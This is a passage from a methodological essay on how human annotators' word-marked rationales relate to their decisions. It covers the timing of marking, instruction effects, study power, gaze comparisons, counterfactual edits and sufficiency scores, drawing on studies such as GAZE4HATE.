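Workers marked more than twice as many words when given the long-phrase examples as when given the instruction about removing words. Integrated gradients ranked first of the five methods under two sets of instructions and third under the other five, although neither the classifier nor its explanations had changed. The agreement figures are somewhat inflated because, for each sentence, they use only the worker out of three who agreed best with the method. With only 100 sentences, I wouldn't make much of any single change in rank. But the differences are large enough that if a timing study used two sets of instructions, researchers could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of timing.

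Instructions that refer to a label the worker has chosen would fail in a timing study, because workers who mark words before classifying have not chosen one yet. Jakobsen and colleagues used such instructions for their CoS-E questions, which asked about removing words and referred to "your chosen label". Workers had agreed with each other most when asked about removing words. "Mark the words that support your label" has the same problem, and it also leaves out words that count against the label.

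An instruction such as "Mark every word that matters for deciding whether this review is positive or negative" would work for all four groups. It makes sense both before and after a decision, and it covers negative words such as "thin" as well as positive ones such as "superb". Any examples of marked reviews should also be the same for every group.

Chiang and Lee also had trouble with careless workers. About 17% of the CoS-E annotations from workers with approval rates above 80% contained no marks, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject such work. The share was about 1.7% among workers with approval rates above 95%, but some of them marked only the first word or apparently random words. A timing study should use a trial task to screen out careless annotators before it assigns people to groups. Removing them after assignment may leave groups that are no longer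 comparable if one procedure is more tedious than the other.

### How asking for evidence changes the label

The experiment includes a label-only group because people may decide differently when they have to give evidence. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) found a large effect of this kind in *Why Is That Relevant?*. Crowd workers rated how relevant web pages were to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. In one version of the task they gave only a rating, and in the other they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers collected 3,500 ratings of 700 pages for each version. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) later analysed the experiment in more detail in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*.

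When judging whether a page was relevant at all, a single worker agreed with the expert rating 65% of the time when not asked for an excerpt and 80% of the time when asked for one. Agreement between workers, corrected for chance, rose from 0.61 to 0.79. The researchers calculated these figures without using the excerpts, so the improvement came entirely from asking for them.

Requiring people to give evidence can make their labels more accurate, but it complicates a study of timing, because those people may not be making the same decision as people who only choose a label.

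Experienced workers took hardly any longer when asked for an excerpt. Those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without. They made up only 8% of workers but supplied about half of the ratings. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that both versions of the task require the same thinking, and that the excerpt only makes it explicit.

The times don't establish this, and Zaidan and colleagues' times didn't establish their similar argument either. Two seconds is barely enough to copy a passage, so experienced workers presumably saved time elsewhere. They may also have decided first and then copied the first passage that fitted. McDonnell and colleagues themselves expected workers to pick one of the first plausible passages, because faster workers earned more.

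The task descriptions in both articles leave open whether workers rated the page before or after they copied the excerpt, so anyone who reuses the data should check the picture of the instructions that Kutlu and colleagues include. If the rating came first, finding the excerpt could have improved it only if workers went back and changed it. If they didn't, any improvement must have come from reading more carefully because they knew they would need evidence. Late markers in a timing study have the same reason to read carefully, so their labels need to be compared with the label-only group's, just as the early markers' labels do.

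Payment is another possible explanation. Both versions paid five cents, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have avoided, abandoned or rushed the version that looked slower. That could have left more conscientious workers doing it. Experience doesn't seem to be the reason, since experienced workers did a similar share of both versions, and experienced and new workers alike were more accurate with excerpts. A timing study can reduce the payment problem by assigning people to a version after they accept the job, paying for the expected time, and reporting how many in each group gave up.

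Early marking may change the label more than late marking does. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found a similar pattern in three language models that played respondents in a survey about affordable housing. When the models gave a reason after choosing, 96.4%, 79.4% and 98.6% of their choices matched those they made without giving a reason. When they gave the reason first, 79.4%, 70.3% and 64.7% matched. People may well react differently, but if they behaved the same way, early and late markers would often be explaining different choices.

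To measure how marking words affects the labels people choose, researchers can compare each review's share of "positive" labels in the label-only group with its share in the two groups that also marked words. They have to compare individual reviews because an overall average would hide changes in opposite directions. If early marking changes many labels, the marks can still show how those annotators decided, but not how they would have decided without marking.

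### Using the same people or different people

The simplest design puts each annotator in one group, but it needs many people because some annotators mark two words in a review and others mark ten. Alternatively, each annotator can mark early for one block of reviews and late for another, which removes most of this variation.

When the same annotator marks both early and late, habits can carry over. After twenty reviews of early marking, she may keep looking for words to mark when she only has to read. Half the annotators should therefore start with early marks and the other half with late marks. The first blocks alone then form an experiment with different people in each group. If their results differ from those of the full data, the first-block results are more reliable.

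Each annotator should normally see a review only once, because someone who marks the same review early and then late may repeat the marks she remembers. A longer interval makes this less likely. In *PALRACE* (2021), people saw a question without its possible answers and marked up to five relevant words in the passage. At least a week later, they answered questions from passages in which only the marked words were legible.

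But the longer the interval, the more likely people are to change their minds. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and assign each segment one of seven functions. The expert did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. Agreement between attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The same person can therefore give quite different answers months later even when the procedure hasn't changed, although film reviews leave much less room for interpretation and other readers might be more consistent.

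A study that repeats reviews needs some annotators to follow the same procedure both times, to measure how much their marks change when the timing doesn't. If an annotator's early marks overlap by 0.70 with her early marks a month later, and by 0.62 with her late marks, timing can account for at most the 0.08 difference between the two overlaps. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* used repeats to measure how consistent its annotators were, but with only three texts, which is too few for a precise estimate.

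### Choosing the reviews

A timing study should mostly use reviews of several sentences that contain both praise and criticism, since annotators are more likely to drop a reason once it conflicts with their label. A review that contains only the word "superb" would show little about timing, because everyone will mark that word. Chiang and Lee deliberately chose sentences whose sentiment was obvious. A few obvious reviews are useful as a check. If early and late marks differ as much on those as on the mixed ones, the two groups may understand the task differently.

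Researchers can ask a separate group to label a larger set of reviews and keep those on which about 70% to 90% agree. Reviews that split annotators evenly should be avoided because they would leave few people who chose the same label to compare. Researchers should also let annotators choose "neutral" and mark nothing. Jakobsen and colleagues allowed neutral labels to avoid forcing people to justify a sentiment they did not see.

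### Whether to hide the text after the choice

Late markers need to see the review again to mark it. In the main comparison, the review should stay on the screen, because most existing datasets were made that way. But a difference between early and late marks could then arise because late markers forgot their reasons or found new ones in the text.

The experiment could hide the review as soon as the annotator has chosen a label and ask her to type the words that mattered. She then sees the review again and marks it as usual. Words that she marks but did not type may be reasons she found after deciding, or reasons she remembered only when she saw the words again. Typing from memory could influence the later marks, so these annotators should form a separate group.

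### How many annotators are needed

The number of annotators needed depends on the size of the effect the study should be able to detect. A useful measure is the share of each annotator's marks that count against her own label. To calculate it, two people who don't know which group the marks came from can sort the marked words into praise and criticism.

If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of this share between annotators and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, the usual rule of thumb is

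$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

annotators per group. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the 5% significance level. With $\sigma = 0.20$, a difference of 0.10 requires 64 annotators in each group, and a difference of 0.05 requires 256. The calculation that subtracts the effect in the supplied-label groups involves four groups instead of two, and needs twice as many people in each. A pilot study can supply a realistic value for $\sigma$.

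Adding reviews makes each annotator's average more precise but can't replace adding annotators, because we would learn little about annotators in general from a hundred reviews by five people.

### Comparing early and late marks

People disagree about what to mark even if they follow the same procedure, so some disagreement between early and late markers is inevitable. The useful comparison is between the agreement within each group and the agreement across groups. Let $A_{EE}$ be the average overlap between two early markers of the same review, $A_{LL}$ the average between two late markers, and $A_{EL}$ the average between an early and a late marker. The timing gap is

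$$G = \frac{A_{EE} + A_{LL}}{2} - A_{EL} .$$

Suppose the overlap is 0.60 among early markers, 0.56 among late markers and 0.44 across the two groups. The average overlap within groups is 0.58, so the timing gap is 0.58 − 0.44 = 0.14. If the overlap across the groups were 0.57, the gap would be only 0.01. Early and late markers would then agree about as well as people who followed the same procedure, even though an overlap of 0.57 may look low.

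A gap shows an effect of timing only if the groups differ in nothing else. In *LiTEx* (2025), two new annotators marked words in 201 sentence pairs from e-SNLI. Their marks had an overlap (IoU) of 0.889 with each other but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original e-SNLI marks, a gap of about 0.20. Both groups had received the label before marking, but the new annotators were also given a written explanation and marked the words that supported it, whereas the original workers wrote their explanations after marking. A researcher who collected early marks today and compared them with the late marks in an old dataset could find a gap of this size for similar reasons.

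Differences in how many words people mark can also produce a gap. If an early marker marks six words and a late marker marks three of the same six, their token F1 is 0.67, although they don't contradict each other. Researchers should report how many words each group marked. They could instead limit everyone to five words, as *PALRACE* did, but this would hide any effect of timing on how much people mark.

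Annotators who chose different labels need to be analyzed separately. Agreement on labels is a poor guide to agreement on words, as two examples in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) show. For one sentence pair, annotators all chose the same label, but their agreement on the words was only 0.08, barely better than chance. For another, their labels split 30%, 40% and 30%, but their agreement on the words was 0.43.

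It is best to calculate the timing gap twice, once for all pairs of annotators and once for pairs who chose the same label. Using all pairs preserves the random assignment but includes any effect of marking on the label. Using only pairs with matching labels removes much of that effect, but if early marking changed some people's labels, the early and late markers who remain may no longer be comparable.

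To check whether a gap could be due to chance, researchers can randomly reassign the "early" and "late" labels among annotators, keeping each person's marks together, and recalculate the gap several thousand times. If the observed gap is 0.14 and only 2% of the shuffles produce one at least that large, chance is an unlikely explanation. Treating every pair of annotators as a separate observation would make the result look more certain than it is, because each person appears in many pairs. Repeating the calculation on random samples of the reviews shows whether a few reviews produced the whole effect.

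The gap doesn't show what changed, so researchers have to look at the marks, for example to see whether people who mark late drop words like "thin" or add more praise from the end of the review.

### Allowing for noise when comparing gaze with marks

Researchers can compare marks with gaze by correlating the average dwell time on each word with the share of annotators who marked it. Measuring the overlap between sets of words doesn't work here, because gaze gives every word a dwell time instead of selecting a set. A low correlation, such as 0.30, may occur because people mark different words from the ones they look at longest, or because both measures are noisy.

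The reliability of each measure helps to separate these explanations. It is the correlation one would expect if one repeated the measurement with a new group of the same size. If the reliability is 0.50 for gaze and 0.72 for marks, the corrected correlation is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{gaze}} \times r_{\text{marks}}}} = \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.72}} = \frac{0.30}{0.60} = 0.50 .$$

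The formula treats each score as a stable part plus random noise. Noise spreads the scores out without making gaze and marks vary together, so it pulls the correlation towards zero. The 0.60 in the denominator is the noise ceiling, the correlation one would expect to observe if the stable parts of gaze and marks were identical.

The ceiling depends on the number of people. If $r_1$ is the correlation between two individuals, the reliability of an average over $k$ people is

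$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1} .$$

Four readers whose dwell times correlate at 0.20 give a reliability of 0.50, and six annotators whose marks correlate at 0.30 give 0.72. Doubling the number of readers and annotators would raise the reliabilities to 0.67 and 0.84, and the expected correlation between gaze and marks would rise from 0.30 to 0.37, although the underlying correlation would still be 0.50. Two studies of the same underlying correlation can therefore report different values if they use different numbers of readers or annotators.

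The correction is sensitive to errors in the reliabilities. If the reliability of gaze were 0.30 instead of 0.50, the same observed correlation would be corrected to 0.65. The correction also assumes that the noise in gaze is unrelated to the noise in marks, which is doubtful when both come from the same people. Papers should report the uncorrected correlation and both reliabilities alongside the corrected value.

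Das and colleagues used agreement between people as a benchmark for their models. Maps of the regions that different people sharpened had an average correlation of 0.623, while the best model's attention correlated with these maps at only 0.264. A model could score higher than 0.623. If people differed only through random noise, a model that perfectly captured what they had in common would correlate with a single person's map at $\sqrt{0.623}$, or about 0.79.

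People may also agree partly for reasons that have little to do with the question. A map that highlighted the middle of every picture correlated at 0.458 with the human maps. In text, word length can also produce such agreement, so a gaze study should report how well word length alone predicts dwell times, alongside the noise ceiling.

Correcting for noise doesn't isolate timing, because looking and marking are different activities. The crossed design lets researchers address this by comparing the same gaze data with both early and late marks. If the corrected correlation is 0.70 with early marks and 0.50 with late ones, the difference between looking and marking can't explain the drop, because it is present in both comparisons.

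## Testing whether the marked words influenced the decision

Even marks that agreed perfectly with gaze would not prove that the marked words influenced the label. An annotator may look at "superb" and later mark it because it stands out, even though the reviewer's cheerful tone made her choose "positive". A word influenced her decision if changing it would have changed how likely she was to choose that label. Marks and gaze both come from a single version of the text, so they can't show how she would have labeled another version. To find out, researchers have to change the text and compare the labels.

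### Editing words and collecting new labels

For short reviews, the most direct test has five steps:

1. Ask annotators to label the original reviews and mark words.
2. Make several edited versions of each review, with one word changed in each. Some of the changed words should be ones that nobody marked, because otherwise the test can find intrusions but not omissions.
3. Assign the original and edited versions at random to new annotators, so that nobody sees two versions of the same review.
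4. Subtract the share of "positive" labels for each edited version from the share for the original. The difference is the word's effect.
5. Compare the effects with the share of the first annotators who marked each word.

The table shows invented results for "The plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout".

| Change | Share of positive labels | Effect of the original word | Share who marked it |
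|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | | |
| "superb" to "adequate" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| "thin" to "simple" | 0.96 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| "acting" to "music" | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Here "thin" made people slightly less likely to choose "positive", but hardly anyone marked it, so it is an omission. "Acting" is an intrusion by this test, although annotators may have marked it only to show what "superb" referred to.

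Smaller effects take more annotators to detect. By the rule of thumb from the previous part, about 33 annotators per version are enough to detect the effect of "superb", but "thin" would need about 290. Asking annotators for a rating on a scale instead of a label usually reduces these numbers, because a rating can change even if the label doesn't.

Researchers can also let other people decide what to edit. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They also collected revisions of sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, and three other workers checked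 the new label of each pair. Those workers judged a label they were given, so for a test of influence it would be better to let them choose one.

Two workers revised each film review, and they often changed different words. The average overlap (IoU) between their changes was 0.26 overall, 0.42 for reviews of up to 50 words, and 0.16 for the longest reviews. There are evidently many ways to reverse the sentiment of a long review, so a mismatch between an annotator's marks and one worker's changes is weak evidence against the marks.

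A reversed label also shows only that the changes together were enough to reverse it. To find out which ones mattered, researchers would have to undo them one at a time and collect labels again. Some changes have no counterpart among the annotators' highlights. One worker made praise sarcastic by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks, and an annotator can't highlight quotation marks that aren't in the original.

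The words editors leave unchanged are also informative. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that a simple classifier had learned to treat "horror" as a strongly negative word. The editors kept the word when they reversed a review's sentiment, so it doesn't determine the label, though it could still change the label of a mixed review.

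In the same paper, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. When they replaced all the words that editors had changed, a simple classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell by 28.7 percentage points. When they replaced the other words instead, it rose by 1.5 points. In the same test on Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews, accuracy fell by 16.9 points when they replaced the highlighted words and by 14.6 points when they replaced the others. They conclude that the words people mark are analogous to causes of the label. But the experiment measured what classifiers can learn from those words, and nobody relabelled the altered reviews, so it doesn't show which words influenced an annotator.

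### When two cues are each enough

Changing one word at a time can miss words that the annotator used. Suppose she reads "Superb acting. Brilliant script. Far too long." She scores the first two sentences +2 each and the last −1, and chooses "positive" if the total is above zero. Replacing either "Superb" or "Brilliant" with a neutral word lowers the total from +3 to +1, so she still chooses "positive" even though she used both words.

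| Version | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | +3 | Positive |
| Without "Superb acting" | +1 | Positive |
| Without "Brilliant script" | +1 | Positive |
| Without either | −1 | Negative |

Suppose an annotator used two sentences of praise to choose her label, but removing either one leaves the label unchanged. A test that removes them one at a time would find that neither had an effect, and would wrongly class her marks as intrusions. Removing both would change the label and show that at least one of them mattered. Shapley values would divide the credit equally between the two. Collecting a rating as well as a label would also help, because her rating would probably drop if either sentence were missing.

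Even testing every combination doesn't always show which words an annotator used. A second annotator might stop reading as soon as she finds a clear opinion. In the full review, she would choose "positive" after "Superb acting" and never get to the script. Without that sentence, she would choose "positive" after "Brilliant script", and without either she would choose "negative". Her labels would match the first annotator's in all four versions, although she used only one piece of praise in the full review. A process record could distinguish the two annotators by showing that the second never looked at "Brilliant script" in that review.

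Redundant cues are common in real datasets. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give the example of a Wikipedia comment with two insults, only one of which the annotator had marked. The marked insult was enough for a classifier to recognise a personal attack, but removing it lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001 because the other insult remained.

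Carton and colleagues tested for redundancy across a whole dataset by randomly moving growing shares of the marked words back into the unmarked text. If several marked words are each enough for the label, the remaining marks stay sufficient even after many have been removed. Comprehensiveness falls quickly, however, because returning just one of these words makes the unmarked text enough for the label too. Words that work only in combination produce the opposite pattern. The marks in film reviews and personal attacks were largely redundant, while those in e-SNLI mostly depended on each other, as expected when the label describes a relation between two sentences.

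### Negation and broken sentences

The effect of a word can depend on the words around it. Suppose 95% of readers label "The acting is superb" positive and 5% label "The acting is terrible" positive. If we add "not" to both sentences, the figures might be 20% for "not superb" and 60% for "not terrible". Changing "terrible" to "superb" raises the share of positive labels by 90 points without "not" and lowers it by 40 points with it. No single number describes the influence of "superb", so researchers should change "not" and the adjective separately and together.

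Deleting words often breaks the sentence. "The acting is not" has no clear sentiment, and readers may guess the missing word or choose a label at random. Replacing a word keeps the sentence intact but introduces a new meaning. "Adequate" is weak praise at best, so part of the effect in the first table may come from adding "adequate" rather than removing "superb". Using several replacements for each word makes the result less dependent on any one of them. It also helps to choose sentences whose label can be changed by swapping a word or two. *Eyes Don't Lie* (Alaçam, Hoeken and Zarrieß, 2024) did this with hateful statements from an existing dataset.

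### Estimating one person's weights

New annotators won't remember the original review, but they also aren't the person who marked the words. Annotators can react to the same word in opposite ways. If "slow" makes half of them more likely to choose "positive" and the other half less likely, its average effect may be zero even though it influenced everyone.

Policy capturing avoids this by estimating the influence of each cue from many judgments by one person. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, it grew out of Hammond's research on how people use information to make clinical judgments. A version for film reviews could work like this:

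1. List cues that might matter, including some that the annotator would be unlikely to give as reasons. The list might be praise for the acting, a complaint about the plot, and whether it is a horror film.
2. Write reviews in which these cues vary independently. Three cues that are each present or absent give eight combinations, and ten reviews of each make 80.
3. Ask the annotator to rate each review from 1 to 9 and mark the words that mattered.
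4. Estimate the weight of each cue with a regression:

$$\text{rating}_j = b_0 + b_1\,\text{acting}_j + b_2\,\text{plot}_j + b_3\,\text{horror}_j + \varepsilon_j .$$

5. Compare the weights with how often she marked each cue when it was present.

Suppose praise for the acting adds 2.0 points to her ratings, a complaint about the plot subtracts 1.2, and the horror genre subtracts 0.8. She marks the praise in 90% of the reviews that contain it and the complaint in 70%, but never marks "horror". Genre then makes up a fifth of the total weight (0.8 out of 4.0) and is missing from all her rationales.

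These weights measure influence because the researchers varied the cues. In ordinary reviews, praise for the acting often comes with praise for the script, so a regression may not separate their effects on the annotator's labels. The weights are also averages over many reviews, so they don't show that genre decided any particular label.

Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, reviewed studies that compared such weights with the weights people said they used. Most participants were clinical psychologists or stockbrokers. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people had poor insight into their own judgments, because every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all the studies found at least some agreement.

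They also wanted people's reports to be more accurate than an outsider's guess. A stockbroker's stated weights should predict her actual weights better than the weights she gave before seeing any cases or the weights she attributes to a colleague. An annotation study could ask people beforehand which kinds of words usually make a review positive. If those answers predict an annotator's weights as well as her marks do, the marks provide no evidence that she knew what had influenced her in these reviews.

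More recent work is more favourable to self-reports. In five studies, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to choose between options with several attributes and then describe how they had chosen. They compared these descriptions with the process they inferred from the choices with a computational model. Morris presents the findings as a challenge to the classic view that people have limited insight into how they decide. However, it may be easier to report how one weighed a few defined attributes than to identify the influential words in a page of prose.

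Some of the discrepancies in the older studies may come from the regression equations. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors, and found that both often interpreted factors in combination. A regression that only adds up separate factors would misdescribe such a person, even if she knew exactly how she made her judgments. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* supports this explanation. When people's stated weights described an essentially additive rule, the judgments predicted from those weights agreed closely with those predicted by regression.

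The weights can also change with the amount of information. Birnbaum (1976) found that a cue had less effect on people's predictions when more cues were available. So an estimate of how much "superb" matters in one-sentence reviews would probably be too high for long ones.

### Showing only the marked words

The third test is whether the marked words are enough to determine the label. Researchers hide the rest of the review and ask new readers to label what remains. If they choose "positive" after seeing only "acting" and "superb", the marked words are sufficient. Other readers should see the same number of randomly chosen words, since people can sometimes guess the label from very few words.

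Carton and colleagues ran this test on six datasets with classifiers in place of readers. Their measure of sufficiency reverses the one in ERASER, so that higher is better. With $p(x)$ for the classifier's confidence in its label given the full text, and $p(r)$ for its confidence in the same label given only the marked words, it is

$$S(r) = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(r)\big).$$

A classifier that leans towards one label can make worthless marks look sufficient. In the Wikipedia data, annotators marked little or nothing in comments without a personal attack, and the classifier predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. Carton and colleagues therefore rescaled the score so that an empty text $\varnothing$ gets zero:

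$$S_{\text{norm}}(r) = \frac{S(r) - S(\varnothing)}{1 - S(\varnothing)} .$$

If the confidence is 0.92 for the full review, 0.85 for the marked words and 0.50 for an empty text, the raw score is 0.93 and the rescaled one is 0.35/0.42, or about 0.83.

Human rationales often scored poorly. In five of the six datasets, their raw sufficiency was lower for the most accurate type of classifier than for simpler ones. Some low scores came from incomplete marking. For a claim about the year the album *No Way Out* came out, the annotator had not marked the album's title, and the score was 0.005. In another case, the annotator had marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other, which is enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the score was only 0.002 because the classifier had not learned that the two words conflict. Human readers would have recognized that the marked words were sufficient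 in the second case but not in the first.

Classifiers may also do badly on marked words alone because they were never trained on such fragments. When Carton and colleagues trained them on only the marked words, their accuracy on this kind of input improved in four of the six datasets.

A sufficiency score also depends on the unmarked words. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) give an example in which a classifier was more confident that a film review was positive when it saw only "the greatest family-oriented" than when it saw the whole sentence. In most of their comparisons, classifiers were right more often on the texts with the least sufficient rationales, the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues had expected. They conclude that the score mainly reflects how the context affects the prediction, and is a poor guide to how informative the marked words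 are in themselves.

Sufficiency scores also depend on how researchers combine several annotators' marks. Kamp and colleagues found that in HateXplain, the words marked by at least one annotator were more sufficient than the words marked by all of them. A low score for the words that all annotators marked therefore doesn't mean that each annotator's own marks were insufficient.

A high score shows that the words can support the label, but not that the annotator used them. An annotator who decided because of the cheerful tone and then marked "superb" would easily get a high score. In the picture experiment by Das and colleagues, people who already knew the answer produced better evidence for other viewers than people who had to work it out.

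A less accurate record of the decision can even score better on this test. An annotator may weigh "thin", "but" and "superb" before choosing a label. If she marks all three, some readers may hesitate over the label, whereas nearly everyone will choose "positive" if she marks only "superb". An accurate mark can also fail the test. If an annotator marks only "superb" in "The acting is not superb", she may have correctly identified a word she used, but readers who don't see "not" will choose the wrong label.

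A useful control is to have a second group mark words for the same labels without first choosing the labels themselves. If readers recover the label equally well from either group's words, that result is not evidence that the original annotators marked the words that had influenced them.

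## Studies that collected both kinds of evidence

At least three studies have both gaze data and marked words for the same texts. Alaçam and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they read possibly hateful sentences, then asked the same people to mark words. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) compares webcam recordings of people's gaze as they answered questions with the answers other people had marked in the texts. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (De Langis and Kang, 2022) compares gaze with marked words for polite, impolite, positive and negative texts.

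In all three, the marks differ from the gaze data in more than their timing.

| Study | Who read | Who marked | Readers' task | Differences besides timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaçam and colleagues | 43 students in a laboratory | The same students | Rate how hateful a sentence is | Looking or clicking |
| Brandl and colleagues | 196 people with webcams | Crowd workers | Find the answer to a question | Looking or clicking, people, instructions |
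| De Langis and Kang | 20 people in a laboratory | Three annotators per text | Read texts of an announced style | Looking or clicking, people, instructions, no label to choose |

### Gaze and marks from the same annotators

The dataset that Alaçam and colleagues built, GAZE4HATE, comes closest to a fair comparison because the same person supplied both kinds of evidence for the same sentence. The participants were native German speakers, and each of them worked through 90 sentences in about 40 minutes. For every sentence they did four things:

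1. They read the sentence at their own pace, for up to 20 seconds, and pressed a key when they had finished.
2. They rated it from 1 (very positive) to 7 (extremely hateful).
3. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5.
4. They clicked the words that had contributed most to their rating.

The published gaze measures all come from the first step, before the rating. They may still not capture the whole decision, because participants were instructed to read as quickly as possible but to "think thoroughly" when they rated the sentence, and some may have made up their minds only then.

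*Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025) reports that the eye tracker kept running during the steps after reading. Researchers could therefore compare where a participant looked while reading with where she looked while choosing words to click. If she clicked a word that she had skipped while reading but studied while choosing, she probably found it after rating the sentence.

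Participants received inconsistent marking instructions. They were first told, in an overview, to mark the parts of the sentence that contribute to its "hateful meaning (if any)", and then, at the last step, to mark the words that contribute to their decision. Someone who followed the overview would mark nothing in a positive sentence. Most participants seem to have followed the later wording, because they marked 33% of the words in sentences they rated positive, 29% in neutral ones and 33% in hateful ones.

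Participants also knew from the beginning that they would have to mark words, which may have changed how they read.

### Agreement with a classifier's explanations

Alaçam and colleagues compared both kinds of evidence with explanations of a hate speech classifier. For each sentence a participant read, they correlated the participant's score for each word with the score from an attribution method. They then averaged the correlations over all participants and sentences. The table shows four of the human measures.

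| Human measure | Gradient times input | Size of the gradient | Shapley values | Readings included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.077 | 3,128 |
| Dwell time | 0.257 | 0.228 | 0.038 | 3,616 |
| Number of fixations | 0.249 | 0.221 | 0.035 | 3,602 |
| Average pupil size | −0.009 | −0.004 | −0.002 | 3,504 |

Marked words agreed best with all three attribution methods. But the figures for marks leave out almost 500 readings that the figures for dwell time include, presumably because a correlation is undefined if a participant marked every word or none. If participants marked nothing in most of those readings, the average for marks omits the cases in which they found no word worth marking. Recalculating the dwell-time figures for the remaining 3,128 readings would make the comparison fairer.

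The correlations with Shapley values may be near zero because Shapley values have a sign, while dwell time and marks do not. A word that counts strongly against a label gets a large negative Shapley value, whereas both gradient methods were set up to give only the size of a word's influence. If a participant looked for a long time at words for and against a label, or marked them, the dwell times or marks would agree with the size of the Shapley values but not with the signed values.

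Alaçam and colleagues never report how well gaze and marks agree with each other, although they present the dataset as a way to find out how the two compare. Their agreement with the classifier's explanations doesn't answer the question. If marks correlate with an explanation at $r_m$ and dwell time correlates with it at $r_g$, the correlation between marks and dwell time can lie anywhere in the range

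$$r_m r_g \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_m^2)(1 - r_g^2)} .$$

For a sentence with the average values of 0.335 and 0.257, the missing correlation between marking a word and looking at it longer is 0.09 ± 0.91, so it could be anywhere from −0.82 to almost 1. Participants may have marked the words they looked at longest, or mostly the words they hardly looked at. The data are public, so anyone can calculate it.

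### What the edited sentences add

GAZE4HATE also contains a version of the editing test from the previous part. Alaçam and colleagues took 20 hateful statements about women and changed a few words in each to make one neutral and one positive version. "Women belong in the kitchen" became "Pots belong in the kitchen" and "Women belong in the government". The other 30 sentences had no counterparts and helped hide the pattern from participants.

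Some edits changed the ratings less than the researchers had intended. Nearly everyone rated "Women can do nothing and are too stupid" as hateful, but participants also rated "Minions can do nothing and are too stupid" as hateful on average. The insults were evidently enough for a hateful rating. Participants who marked "women" in the original may still have used the word in their decision, as can happen with other redundant cues.

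Replacing "women" with "pots" makes the kitchen sentence harmless. Alaçam and colleagues report that annotators marked "women" in the hateful version but did not mark "pots" in the harmless one. As with comments that contain no insult, people have trouble pointing to the words that make a text unobjectionable.

The whole dataset shows a similar tendency. Words that were both edited and marked made up 13.0% of the words in sentences that participants rated hateful, compared with 8.1% in neutral sentences and 8.3% in positive ones, although participants marked about the same share of words in all three.

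The gaze results are harder to interpret. Dwell time differed significantly between sentences rated hateful, neutral and positive only on edited words that participants had not marked. This could mean that gaze responds to influential words that people fail to mark. But the difference could also come from the words themselves, since "pots" and "women" differ in length and frequency in German as they do in English. Alaçam and colleagues describe these results as a glimpse of a larger analysis and report only significance levels, not the size or direction of the differences.

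Another weakness of using the edited sentences to test influence is that every participant rated all three versions, in random order. Someone who had just read that women belong in the kitchen might have reacted differently to the sentence about pots.

### Predicting a person's rating

Participants' marks agreed with the classifier's explanations better than their gaze did, but gaze sometimes improved a classifier more than marks did. Alaçam and colleagues trained small networks to predict whether a particular participant had rated a sentence hateful. Each network received a numerical summary of the sentence from one of four language models, and some versions also received the participant's gaze or marks. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and other sentences.

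| Language model | Text only | With dwell time | With the best gaze measure | With marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| BERT trained on hate speech | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| German LLaMA 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| German Mistral | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Gaze seems to have helped more than marks for two of the four models, Mistral and the BERT trained on hate speech. However, the researchers tried eleven gaze measures, and the column for the best one shows the highest of their scores, while marks had only one attempt. Even if gaze contained no useful information, the highest of eleven scores would usually beat the text-only score by luck.

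Luck may explain much of the result for Mistral. The gaze measure that helped it most was whether the reader's eyes had jumped back from a word to an earlier one, but in a separate test this measure had not differed between hateful and other sentences. Dwell time had differed clearly, yet Mistral did slightly worse with it than with the text alone. The BERT trained on hate speech gives better evidence that gaze helps, since its score improved with all eleven measures, but dwell time beat the marks by only about 0.01.

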